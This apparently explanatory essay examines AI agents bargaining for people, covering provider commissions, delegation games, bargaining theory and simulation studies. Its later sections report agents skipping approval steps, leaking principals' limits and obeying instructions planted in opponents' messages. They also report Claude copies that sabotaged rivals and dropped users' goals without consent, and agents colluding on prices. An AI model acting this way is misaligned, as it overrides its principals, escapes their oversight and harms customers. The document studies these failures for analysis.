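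The same company can also run the AI agents on both sides of a deal, as in Kolt's case of two customers whose agents haggle over a price. The law forbids a human agent from helping the other party in his principal's transaction. But even if the company keeps the two AI agents completely separate, one side may do better. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated bargaining over supply contracts. When the same model played buyer and seller, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. A seller who deals through one of the Qwen models could therefore regularly get the smaller share, without anyone intending it, and would struggle to notice from a few sales. These results are not evidence that any provider steers deals for its own benefit.

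### A commission from the seller

The company behind the software can have a conflict of interest with the user, even though the software itself has none. The user writes the mandate, but the provider trains the model and may decide which shops it can reach, so the provider is in effect a second principal. Aghion and Tirole argue that having several superiors gives a subordinate more real authority. With an AI agent, much of this extra authority probably goes to the provider, because the provider can retrain the agent and the user can't.

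Suppose the buyer's agent finds two bicycles. Offer A would leave the buyer $20 better off and offer B $15, so A is worth $5 more to her. Seller B pays the provider a $6 commission and seller A pays none. Either seller would make $8 on the sale before any commission.

| Agent chooses | Buyer gains | Provider gains | Seller gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | $20 | $0 | $8 | $28 |
| Offer B | $15 | $6 | $2 | $23 |

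If the agent picks B, the buyer loses $5 and the provider gains $6, so together they are $1 better off. But the commission comes from seller B's pocket, and B creates $5 less value in total. An approval step probably won't prevent this, because the buyer hasn't seen A and $15 is better than nothing.

The effect of disclosure depends on what the provider has to disclose. She wouldn't learn that A exists from a notice that the provider "may earn a commission". If she would need more than $5 worth of time to find A herself, she should still accept B. If she saw both offers and the commission, she could choose A or bargain with the provider, which could pass on $5.50 of its $6 if she takes B. She would then be $20.50 better off, and the provider would keep 50 cents. Seller A might respond by paying a commission too, and both sellers would try to recover the cost through higher prices.

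A *duty of loyalty* would require the agent to choose A without the buyer having to check. In the common law, this duty also bars a human agent from profiting from deals he makes for his principal. The provider would then have to earn its money another way. If it charged $3 per purchase, the buyer would keep $17, more than she gets from the "free" agent that picks B. Any fee below $5 would leave her better off. But the provider makes $6 from the commission, so it has little reason to switch unless loyalty attracts enough extra customers. Loyalty can attract them only if they can tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one, which hidden information makes difficult.

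Kolt suggests a presumption of disloyalty, under which AI agents would have to explain how their actions served the user. That could help the bicycle buyer if the explanation included the offers the agent turned down. Kolt does not settle whether companies may expect their agents to serve the companies' commercial interests to some degree, and does not measure how often providers steer purchases.

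### Agents that have to deal with one another

Perfectly loyal agents can still produce bad results when they interact. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study this mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a *delegation game*, only the agents choose actions, but the agents and their principals each have their own payoffs.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces the payoff to 3 each if both take the motorway, and to 0 each if both take the beach road. The average payoff is highest, at 4, when the cars take different roads. But each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, getting 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beach road and 3 instead of 2 if the other takes the motorway. So both take the motorway and get 3. This is a failure of *cooperation*, even if both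 cars did what was best for their passengers. If a passenger preferred the beach road and the car took the motorway anyway, that would be a failure of *control*.

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. They first put both sets of payoffs on a common scale, because payoffs of 1 and 2 can express the same preferences as 10 and 20. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0.
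- *Individual capability* is how much an agent achieves of what it could, given what the others do. If it could have gained anything from $0 to $40 and gained $30, it scores 0.75.
- *Collective alignment* is how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's average payoff.
- *Collective capability* is how far the agents avoid the losses that selfish choices would cause. If the two cars both take the motorway, they score 0, and if they find a way to split up, they score 1.

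Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals fall short of their best possible average payoff. In simplified form:

principals' loss ≤ loss from misalignment + loss from agents' mistakes + loss from failed cooperation + remainder

The remainder accounts for agents that give the principals' interests the wrong relative weight. Suppose each agent ranks the possible deals exactly as its principal would, but one treats a $10 loss as trivial when its principal needs the money for rent. The agents may then agree on a deal that can't be improved for one principal without hurting the other, even though another deal would have a higher total benefit.

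Sourbut and colleagues prove that control alone does not guarantee a good outcome. Agents can share their principals' aims exactly, and each make the best choice available to it, yet still produce almost the worst possible result for everyone. In some games, small mistakes are also enough to ruin a good outcome. They tested the theory on randomly generated games with about ten possible outcomes each, varying one of four measures at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily in such small games. These tests check the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real agents behave.

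Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the four measures from observed results, and found capability much harder to estimate than alignment. An observer sees only the outcomes the agents reached, so she can't easily tell how much better they could have done. The bicycle buyer has the same difficulty with a single offer.

The model gives every agent exactly one principal, who delegates everything, so it can't represent a provider that earns commissions or a user who approves purchases. It also includes only the principals' payoffs, although cooperation between agents can hurt other people. Kolt warns that agents for competing shops might learn to collude on prices. The model would include the shops' gains from this but omit their customers' losses.

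An average payoff also does not show who got the better deal. In the original bicycle sale, the buyer's and seller's payoffs average $20 at any price between $40 and $80.

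## Bargaining theory: how agents could shift power between the parties

Two loyal and competent agents could agree on any price between $40 and $80. Bargaining theorists try to predict the price from each side's patience, alternatives and information, all of which AI agents could change.

### A weight for each side's power

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. Later economists added a weight for each side's bargaining power. In the bicycle sale, the *weighted Nash bargaining solution* is the price p that maximises

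(80 − p)^w × (p − 40)^(1 − w)

where w is the buyer's weight, between 0 and 1. If both people care only about money, the buyer gets the fraction w of the surplus, so the price is 80 − 40w. Equal weights give $60, where the product of the two gains is 20 × 20 = 400. At $50 it would be only 30 × 10 = 300. If the buyer's weight is 0.75, however, the price is $50.

Nash derived the version with equal weights from four conditions. The bargainers leave no gain unused, and bargainers in identical positions gain equally. The result stays the same if their preferences are measured in different units, or if available deals they wouldn't have chosen are removed.

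Strictly speaking, the gains in the formula are what the outcome is worth to each person, which may not be proportional to dollars. Suppose the seller needs rent money, so the first few dollars matter most to him, and his benefit grows with the square root of his gain. The price then falls to about $53, even with equal weights. An agent that treated every dollar alike might hold out for $60, but if the buyer walked away, the seller would still need rent money.

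The weight describes a result without explaining it. Saying that a better agent raises the buyer's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 only restates that the price fell from $60 to $50.

### A rival at $65 and a rival at $55

Suppose the buyer's agent finds an equally good bicycle for $65, which shrinks the surplus between her and the first seller to $25. If they split it equally, the price drops to $52.50.

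Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, question this method. The buyer gains $20 at a price of $60 but would gain only $15 by leaving for the rival, so the seller can ignore her threat to leave, and the price stays at $60. If the rival asked $55, she would gain $25 by leaving, so the seller would have to match that price to keep her, but he would not have to go lower. Under this *outside-option principle*, an alternative changes the deal only if somebody would otherwise leave to take it.

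| Rival's price | Split the remaining surplus | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | $60 | $60 |
| $65 | $52.50 | $60 |
| $55 | $47.50 | $55 |

In the experiment, the principle predicted agreements well compared with the conventional method of splitting what remains.

The two methods make different assumptions about what happens while the parties disagree. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that bargaining by alternating offers leads towards Nash's solution if the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets without a deal, is chosen correctly. If the parties can keep haggling and lose only time, the disagreement point is haggling without a sale, which is worth nothing to either of them, and the rival matters only as an alternative that a party can leave to take.

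But if the platform might close the session at any moment, and the buyer would then buy the $65 bicycle, disagreement would leave her with $15 and the seller with nothing. The price should then be $52.50, so an automatic timeout could be worth $7.50 to her. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), notes that economists commonly use the outside option as the disagreement point in wage talks and ignore this question of timing.

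The price also depends on how the parties make contact. Suppose a second buyer values the first bicycle at $70. If the seller phones the buyers one at a time, the second buyer is little help to him, because an equal split with her would give a price of $55 and he can already get $60 from the first. If he can hold an auction, the second buyer bids until the price reaches $70, and the first buyer pays $10 more than before. An agent that talks to everybody at once can hold an auction instead of making a series of phone calls.

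If everybody has an agent searching for better deals, each person's outside option is itself a bargain with somebody who has other options. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, shows how to solve these bargains together without circular reasoning. In his model, the market forms tiers, and various economic shocks pass through people's outside options from higher tiers to lower ones, but not from lower to higher. Changes in the options of people in lower tiers might therefore have little effect on deals in higher tiers.

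### Patience when waiting is cheap

Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how patience could determine the price. In his model, the parties take turns making offers, and a deal is worth less to them with each round of delay. Each offer has to be just good enough that the other side gains nothing by refusing it and making a counteroffer.

Suppose each round of delay reduces a deal's value to both sides by 10 percent, and the buyer makes the first offer. She offers the seller $18.95 of the surplus and keeps $21.05. If he refused, he could keep $21.05 one round later, but the delay would reduce its value to $18.95, so he accepts immediately, at a price of $58.95. If each round of delay reduced the deal's value by 20 percent for him and only 10 percent for her, she could keep $28.57 and pay $51.43.

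The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter. The division then depends only on how fast each side loses value:

buyer's share = seller's rate of loss ÷ (buyer's rate + seller's rate)

If the deal loses value twice as fast for the seller as for the buyer, the buyer gets two-thirds of the surplus. This share is also the buyer's weight in the Nash formula, so in this model the weight depends on how quickly the deal loses value for each side.

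An agent could greatly change how the surplus is divided if only one side has one. Suppose each hour of haggling reduces the deal's value by 2 percent for a person but by only 0.02 percent for a shop that uses software. The person would get about 1 percent of the surplus, or 40 cents. If she sent an equally patient agent, her share would return to half. These predictions are extreme because they assume that both sides are perfectly rational, know each other's patience and cannot trade elsewhere. Still, they suggest that a firm gains most from automated haggling while its customers still haggle for themselves.

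Someone who needs a bicycle on Monday loses by waiting, even if a tireless agent negotiates for them. Liang and Xu distinguish how much delay actually hurts the principal from the patience written into the agent's instructions. In their simulated supply negotiations, the patience settings accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that their experimental design explained. The most patient setting was not always the best. When delay did the principal little harm, all nine models did best on average as sellers with a setting that matched the principal's real patience, but five of them did better as buyers with a setting that understated it. However, the researchers told each agent the other side's setting. In a real negotiation, the seller would have to guess how patient the buyer was, and the buyer could lie about it.

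If both sides lose almost nothing by waiting, the model may not predict a price. In an example from the survey by Binmore and colleagues, two people divide a dollar in whole cents, and each round of delay costs less than 1 percent. Any division can then be an equilibrium, because even the smallest concession, one cent, costs a bargainer more than waiting another round. Neither side has the usual reason to give up a little to avoid a delay.

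For the bicycle, this happens once a round of delay costs less than a cent, as it may for agents that reply within seconds. Such cases could become common, though Binmore and colleagues thought them unusual in 1989. The price might then depend on a custom such as splitting the difference, or on tendencies a model acquired in training. When Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay from the agents' instructions, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the split still varied with the company that made the model.

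### Private limits and lost deals

The calculations so far assume that each side knows both reservation prices. Usually, the buyer knows only her own $80 and the seller only his own $40. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this ignorance can make the loss of some good deals unavoidable.

Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller, both indifferent to risk, who each know only their own value for the good. The two values are independent, and each could lie anywhere within a range. The ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain. If both people take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, explain that this holds whatever the rules of the bargaining are. AI agents therefore face the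 same limit as people, however many messages they exchange.

Worthwhile deals can fail because each side gains by misstating its value. Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating over a bicycle, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best possible procedure then captures 84 percent of the available gains. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same moment and trade halfway between them if the buyer's is higher. The buyer should offer two-thirds of her value plus $8.33, and the seller should ask for two-thirds of his plus $25. With values of $80 and $40, they name $61.67 and $51.67 and trade at $56.67. If the buyer's value is $60 and the seller's is still $40, she offers only $48.33, which is below his price, and they lose a deal worth $20.

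In about 22 percent of cases, the two offers reveal that a deal would benefit both sides, but the rules still forbid it. Agents would then have an incentive to negotiate again, and if both sides expected that, they would change their first offers.

Doubling the number of buyers and sellers cuts the loss to roughly a quarter, so an agent that brings in more traders may make more deals possible than one that haggles better. The theorem doesn't apply if everybody knows that a deal is worthwhile, because a fixed price between the seller's and buyer's ranges of possible values then works. Efficient trade may also be possible when the two values are related.

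Hidden defects can prevent more trades than hidden limits. Suppose a bicycle is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to its seller, depending on its condition, which only he knows. It is always worth 50 percent more to the buyer. If the buyer offers $60, the seller accepts only if the bicycle is worth $60 or less to him. On average, such a bicycle is worth $30 to him and $45 to her, so she would lose $15. She would lose money on average at any price, so no trade takes place, even though the bicycle is always worth more to her than to him. An agent that could verify repair records would help, but one that was merely good at arguing would not.

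The cost of revealing a reservation price depends on what the other side can do with it. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $40 and thinks the buyer would pay at most $60, so they would split the difference at $50. If her agent reveals that her limit is really $80, an equal split raises the price to $60, and the disclosure costs her $10. If the seller then passes off his own limit as $60, the price becomes $70. If he can make a final offer that she has to accept or refuse, he can charge almost $80. But strict secrecy also has a cost, because it helped to destroy the $20 deal above.

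A provider that represented both sides could try to solve this by asking each side for its limit and closing every worthwhile deal. People would then have a reason to lie to their own agents, so the theorem would still apply. If the provider could instead work out the limits from people's messages and past purchases, more deals could go through, but it would also have the information to decide who gained from them.

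Private information can even make an outside option hurt the person who has it. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who can stop bargaining and sell on the open market. Buyers who value the good less would normally show this by responding slowly, but they can't safely delay if the seller might leave. Buyers who value it more then become less willing to accept the seller's offer immediately, which leaves the seller worse off.

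### Sending an agent tougher than yourself

Sometimes a buyer can gain by giving up her freedom to compromise. As Schelling puts it in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose the buyer would give in at $60 if she bargained herself, but she sends an agent that cannot pay more than $50. The seller gains $10 by accepting $50 and nothing by refusing, so he accepts. Using an agent in this way is called *strategic delegation*.

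A buyer's price limit strengthens her position only if the seller knows about it and believes she can't change it. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues follow Schelling in doubting that people can often make such commitments, since the other side can dismiss a "final offer" as bluster. Software could make them more believable, for instance if a platform showed the seller the buyer's limit and locked it until the evening. An ordinary instruction to a language model is weaker, because the seller can't see it and the model may not obey it. The buyer might also be running a second agent with a higher limit.

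This creates a conflict between bargaining power and human control. If the buyer can change her agent's limit, the seller has a reason to wait for her to do so. If she locks it, she may get a better price, but she can't raise it to save the deal when she learns that the seller won't go below $52. An approval step can also weaken her position, because the seller may expect her to approve $60. But it could help her if the person who must approve is known to be stubborn, as when a purchasing agent reports to a strict finance director.

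Economists applied strategic delegation to firms in the 1980s. John Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner can gain by delegating to a manager who does not simply maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd studied what happens when the owners of competing firms all choose their managers' incentives, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*.

Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle, and the profit on each one is $12 minus $1 for every bicycle the two shops sell in a week. If both managers maximise profit, each shop sells four and makes $16. Now one owner also rewards her manager for sales, and the rival knows it. Her shop sells six, and the rival's best response is to sell three. Her profit rises to $18, while the rival's falls to $9. But if both owners choose their best incentives this way, each shop sells an average of 4.8 bicycles and makes only $11.52.

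Customers benefit from this contest because the bicycles get cheaper. But if the shops compete by setting prices, their owners may prefer less aggressive managers, and customers then pay more even if the managers never coordinate.

Two tough agents can also prevent a deal. Suppose the buyer's and seller's agents each insist on at least $25 of the $40 surplus. The buyer's agent will then pay at most $55 and the seller's will accept no less than $65, so they make no deal and the whole surplus is lost. The table shows the buyer's gain first, then the seller's.

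| | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent insists on $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is flexible | $20, $20 | $15, $25 |
| Buyer's agent insists on $25 | $25, $15 | $0, $0 |

Each side does best to send the opposite kind of agent from the other side, tough or flexible. If neither can see the other's choice, they are in equilibrium when each sends a tough agent a quarter of the time. Both kinds of agent then earn $18.75 on average, and one sale in sixteen fails. If everyone's agent used the same template and insisted on $25, every sale like this would fail.

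The agents might still reach a deal by backing down. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, backing down carries a penalty, and the parties don't know its size when they make their demands. They can end up with no deal, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make that outcome less likely. In the model by Dutta (2024), the parties either make compatible demands and agree immediately, or make incompatible ones and settle after a delay and concessions that carry a penalty. A principal who wants a tough agent therefore has to decide how it may back down and who bears the losses from delay.

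### Which side gains from agents

Easy search tends to help the weaker bargainer more, because an outside option limits how bad a deal can get. A novice with a weight of 0.25 would pay $70 for the bicycle, while an experienced buyer would pay $60. Under the outside-option principle, a rival offer at $65 saves the novice $5 and the experienced buyer nothing. A rival offer at $55 saves them $15 and $5 respectively. The novice also gains more if the parties split the remaining surplus, since the offer at $65 would then save her $11.25 and the experienced buyer $7.50.

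Expertise works similarly. An agent that bargains as well as the experienced buyer saves the novice $10 but adds nothing to the experienced buyer's own skill. Search, however, helps only people who have real alternatives, and a taxpayer in a dispute has none.

The stronger side gains if it can buy a better agent, because bargaining power depends on how the two sides compare. If the novice's agent raises her bargaining weight to 0.5 and the seller's better agent pushes it back to 0.25, she pays $70 again, plus the cost of her agent. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models got better prices in simulations.

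Sellers can also use data from many customers to set *personalised prices*. Suppose a shop has three bicycles, will accept no less than $40 for each, and has three customers who value them at $50, $65 and $80. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it does best at $65, selling two bicycles and gaining $50, while the $80 customer gains $15. If its agent can work out each customer's limit and make final offers, it can sell all three at just below those limits. The total gain rises from $65 to $75, so the market is more efficient, but almost all of the gain goes to the shop and the customers as a group are worse off.

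If all three customers had agents with the same bargaining power as the shop's, they would pay $45, $52.50 and $60, and gain a total of $37.50. The shop would still know their limits, but it could no longer impose a final offer.

A platform's rules may determine whether an agent can shift bargaining power. Binmore and colleagues note in their survey that when only one side may make offers, that side has all the power. Smaller differences in the rules can matter too. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compares a bazaar, where only the person who rejects an offer can then leave, with a "high-tech market", where the person who made the offer can leave too. In theory, the first person to make an offer has much more power in the high-tech market, because the other side can no longer threaten to delay. Sloof's experiment supported this prediction after allowing for participants who disliked unequal results.

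A platform that writes the rules for agents has to choose who makes the first offer, who can leave and when, and how many sellers a buyer's agent can contact at once. If only sellers can make offers, even a buyer with the best available agent may pay almost $80, unless she can buy the bicycle somewhere else.

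## Simulations: AI agents bargaining with one another

Bargaining theory predicts what rational bargainers would do, but language models may behave differently. In a simulation, researchers set both sides' reservation prices, so they can calculate the whole surplus and each agent's share of it. They can also repeat the same deal thousands of times with different models.

### Strong and weak agents

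Zhu and colleagues had nine models haggle over electronic devices, motor vehicles and real estate, starting from real retail prices. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. The budgets ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the seller's cost. The models included GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, all now old, so the patterns are more useful than the exact figures.

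OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave only small ones as a seller, while GPT-3.5 did badly in both roles. The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. The best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6 percentage points in the discount they got from a GPT-3.5 seller, while the best and worst sellers differed by 14.9 points in the discount they gave a GPT-3.5 buyer. If that held in real shops, a shop would gain more from upgrading its agent than a customer would.

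To measure the gap in money, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which every pairing they examined had reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1 sold to a weaker model instead of to a copy of itself, the buyer paid 1 to 2 percent more. When it bought from a weaker model, the seller received 7 to 14 percent less. Zhu and colleagues describe the second figure as lost profit, but they calculated it from payments, so the loss of profit would be larger. If a shop buys a bicycle for $40 and sells it for 14 percent less than $60, its profit is 42 percent lower than it would have been at $60. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so homes dominate these averages and a bicycle buyer shouldn't expect the same percentages.

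The better bargainers were not always the more obedient agents. Buyer agents went over budget in 0.36 percent of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 2.73 percent with o3 and 11.76 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, but GPT-4o-mini also closed few deals. The agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. In some of those cases no deal could have satisfied both sides, so the correct move was to walk away. Weak agents sometimes kept haggling to the limit of 30 rounds after the seller had named a final price.

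Buyers with the largest budgets got discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than those with the smallest, because their agents tended to accept any price within the budget. Several models paid more than the retail price. Often in these cases, the seller had asked about the budget early on, the buyer's agent had answered, and the seller had then raised its price towards that figure. A person who tells her agent she can spend $100 on a bicycle that is on sale for $80 may therefore pay more than if she had given it a lower limit.

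### Supply contracts measured against an equilibrium

Zhu and colleagues ranked models against one another but had no measure of how well an ideal bargainer would have done. Liang and Xu added one. In their simulation, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer expects demand of either about 80 units or about 40, and only the buyer knows which. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail.

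The best order is 80 units for the buyer with strong demand and 40 for the one with weak demand. Allowing for some uncertainty about sales, those orders create surpluses of about $2,160 and $960, respectively. But a buyer with strong demand would like the seller to think its demand is weak, because the seller would then ask for less money.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes its best move given what it believes about the other and correctly revises those beliefs after every offer. If the buyer opens, its order reveals its demand and the two sides agree at once. If the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a buyer with strong demand would accept, and a buyer with weak demand replies with a smaller order in the second round. In equilibrium, agreement takes an average of 1.25 rounds across all the cases.

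Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against copies of themselves, in a total of 2,160 negotiations. The models reached agreement in 98.9 percent of these and captured 95.4 percent of the available surplus, but took an average of 2.98 rounds. One reason was that the sellers' opening offers averaged 60.5 units, roughly midway between the best order sizes for strong and weak demand. A 60-unit contract would cut the surplus in both cases, to about $1,795 with strong demand and $595 with weak demand, so the agents had to keep bargaining to reach a better deal.

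How much the extra rounds matter depends on how much value is lost through delay. Under the delay penalties in Liang and Xu's game, the agents kept 66.2 percent of the surplus, compared with 96.4 percent in equilibrium. But real agents exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat this result as a stress test. A firm whose manager has to approve each round would come closer to those losses than one that lets its agents bargain without such approval.

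The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer got 40 percent of the surplus, compared with about 13 percent in equilibrium. With the positions reversed, the buyer got 71 percent, compared with about 91 percent in equilibrium. All nine models showed this pattern. A principal in a weak position may therefore do better with such agents than with perfectly rational ones, while a principal in a strong position does worse.

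Liang and Xu also found that a stronger model did better against a weaker one from the same company. GPT-5-mini got 35 percent of the surplus when buying from the larger GPT-5.2, which got 52 percent when it was the buyer. Capability was a poor predictor of results between models from different companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model in the study, took 91 percent of the surplus when buying from a copy of itself, but this reflected the copy's weakness as a seller more than the buyer's strength. In 1,440 negotiations between the three companies' best models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller. Google's Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly with its copy but took 67 percent as a buyer against the other two. Testing an agent against itself can therefore hide a weakness that a counterparty would exploit.

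Part of the advantage came from the conversation. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's average share as a buyer rose from 42 to 51 percent, though the broad differences between companies remained.

The models differed most sharply in how often they accepted contracts that lost money for their own principal, which their instructions forbade. The three best models produced no such contracts against copies of themselves and only three in their 1,440 negotiations with one another, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Negotiations with GPT-4o-mini produced such a contract 36 percent of the time, and those with Qwen2.5-14B did so 20 percent of the time. Both are older models that do not reason at length before answering. In most of these errors, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A few lines of ordinary code could check for this before a contract becomes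 binding, but the check would need a figure for what the goods are worth to the principal.

The game has no outside options, and each side knows how much the other loses from delay. It therefore can't show whether an agent would use a rival offer well or bluff about having one.

### Choosing among many sellers

Easier search should help buyers by giving them better alternatives to any one offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a market that Microsoft researchers built, with invented restaurants and building contractors. Customers' assistant agents searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' service agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

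A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. Bansal and colleagues value an order that meets all her requirements at twice the average price of the food, so if the dish costs $11 on average, the order is worth $22 to her. If her agent pays $10 at a restaurant that has everything, she gains $12. If it pays $9 at a restaurant without live music, she loses $9, because an order that misses one requirement counts as worthless, though few real diners are that strict.

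GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the best possible result when the market gave each agent the three best matches. They did worse when they had to write their own searches and sort through the results, but they and the other commercial models still beat the strategy of buying from the cheapest place with the right menu. That strategy ignores amenities, which the agents could ask about, so the agents gained something from talking to businesses, as the scenarios for open markets predict.

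As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. It fell by 44 percent with GPT-5, though the researchers had set that model to reason as little as possible. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them, but its results were no better.

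Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than better quality. Visitors complained of the same behaviour in Kasbah's agents in the 1990s, and the newer agents could have compared offers if they had waited. An agent that could hold an auction among 100 sellers does little for its principal if it pays whoever answers first. Sellers would also learn to spend on speed. The marketplace could remove the advantage of answering first by holding every proposal until a deadline and delivering them together.

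Even an agent that compares products on a page without negotiating can have biases that a seller or platform could exploit. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how position, badges, price and customer ratings affect an agent's choice. Dividing the estimated effect of position or a badge by the estimated effect of price gives a rough idea of how large a price increase a better position or a badge could offset.

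| Agent's instructions | Top row is worth | "Overall pick" badge is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Default, August 2025 | 17% on the price | 138% on the price |
| Default, September 2025 | 40% on the price | 205% on the price |
| Ignore position, September 2025 | 23% on the price | 107% on the price |
| Ignore position and prioritise price, September 2025 | −3% on the price | 4% on the price |

The largest figures assume that the agent reacts to big price differences in the same way as to small ones, so they indicate a large effect rather than predict that someone will pay triple. The order of the rows is still informative. Telling the agent to ignore position weakened the effect of the top row but did not remove it. Telling it to prioritise price almost eliminated both effects, but also reduced the weight it put on customer ratings by about three-quarters. A buyer who wants a cheap bicycle with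 good brakes could therefore end up with a poorly rated one.

The agent also avoided products with a "sponsored" label, which would please many shoppers. But the platform awards the "overall pick" badge, so an agent that trusts it so heavily gives the platform much of the real authority over the purchase. The results also changed enough between August and September to show that a test of an agent can go out of date within a month.

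### Secrets, consent and a changed mandate

A good price also depends on what the agent tells the other side. In Liu's tests of seventeen models, agents accepted terms worse than the principal's limit in 1 to 26 percent of negotiations, depending on the model, and revealed the limit to the counterparty in 2 to 80 percent. Sixteen of the seventeen models revealed the limit more often than they broke it.

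In one case, a customer's agent sought compensation from a broadband company that had offered a $140 credit. The agent, which ran on the model that did best overall, asked for $165 but in the same sentence threatened to complain unless the company agreed to at least $145. The two sides settled on $145.

Liu tested the effect of revealing an agent's limit by adding a sentence that stated it to otherwise similar negotiations. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret won an average of 70 percent of the surplus available to its principal. With the sentence added, it won nothing. Two language models lost about 30 percentage points each in the cases where both versions ended in a deal and the model had not already revealed its limit. The losses would probably be smaller against today's agents, which exploit their opponents less than Liu's scripted counterparty did.

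Agents needed the principal's approval to make some deals and to share some documents. They skipped one of these approval steps in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations. In nearly a third of the situations, the principal tightened the agent's limit partway through. Of the agreements reached after that, 13 percent met the old limit but not the new one.

Agents made more of these mistakes under some kinds of pressure. Claims of urgency or of a legal limit made little difference on average, but counterparty messages containing instructions to the agent raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. A person would usually see that the other side has no right to give orders, but a language model receives its principal's instructions and its opponent's messages as text in the same conversation.

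Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Software blocked nearly all unauthorised commitments but could not stop disclosures because it did not read the agent's messages. More cautious instructions reduced breaches but cut the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 59 to 26 percent. Controlling commitments therefore seems practical even with a mediocre model, while keeping information secret may require a better model or a filter on everything it writes.

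Agents can also settle a conflict between their principals without the principals' consent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. All the models tested began by sabotaging their rivals. With Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust had looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but would favour it. A truce was surely better than sabotage, but the losing users had not agreed to the contest. An agent ought to ask its principal before conceding her main aim.

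### Sellers that stop undercutting one another

Agents that cooperate with each other can harm people outside their agreement. Anthropic tested this with a *Bertrand game*, in which firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. In the textbook version, firms keep undercutting each other until the price falls to cost. Anthropic gave three to eight selling agents the same wholesale cost of 10 and had each maximise its own profit.

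When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Matching rivals' price cuts keeps prices high because it removes the reward for a discount. Suppose three shops buy bicycles for $40 and sell them for $60, and 30 customers a day spread themselves evenly among the cheapest shops. Each shop makes $200 a day. If one shop cuts its price to $55, it sells all 30 bicycles and makes $450 that day. If the others match the next morning, each shop then makes $150 a day, so the first shop gains $250 once and then loses $50 a day. It might still cut its price if it needs cash. But if the rivals' agents match within a minute, the gain shrinks from $250 to about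 17 cents, and no shop has a reason to cut its price.

Whether customers pay too much depends on how far the price stays above cost. Identical prices alone don't show this, because shops that compete fiercely also end up charging the same. Anthropic calls the outcome collusion but doesn't report the average price, the model or the number of runs. In the version with a private channel, the agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of coordination. The evidence from the version without one is harder to judge.

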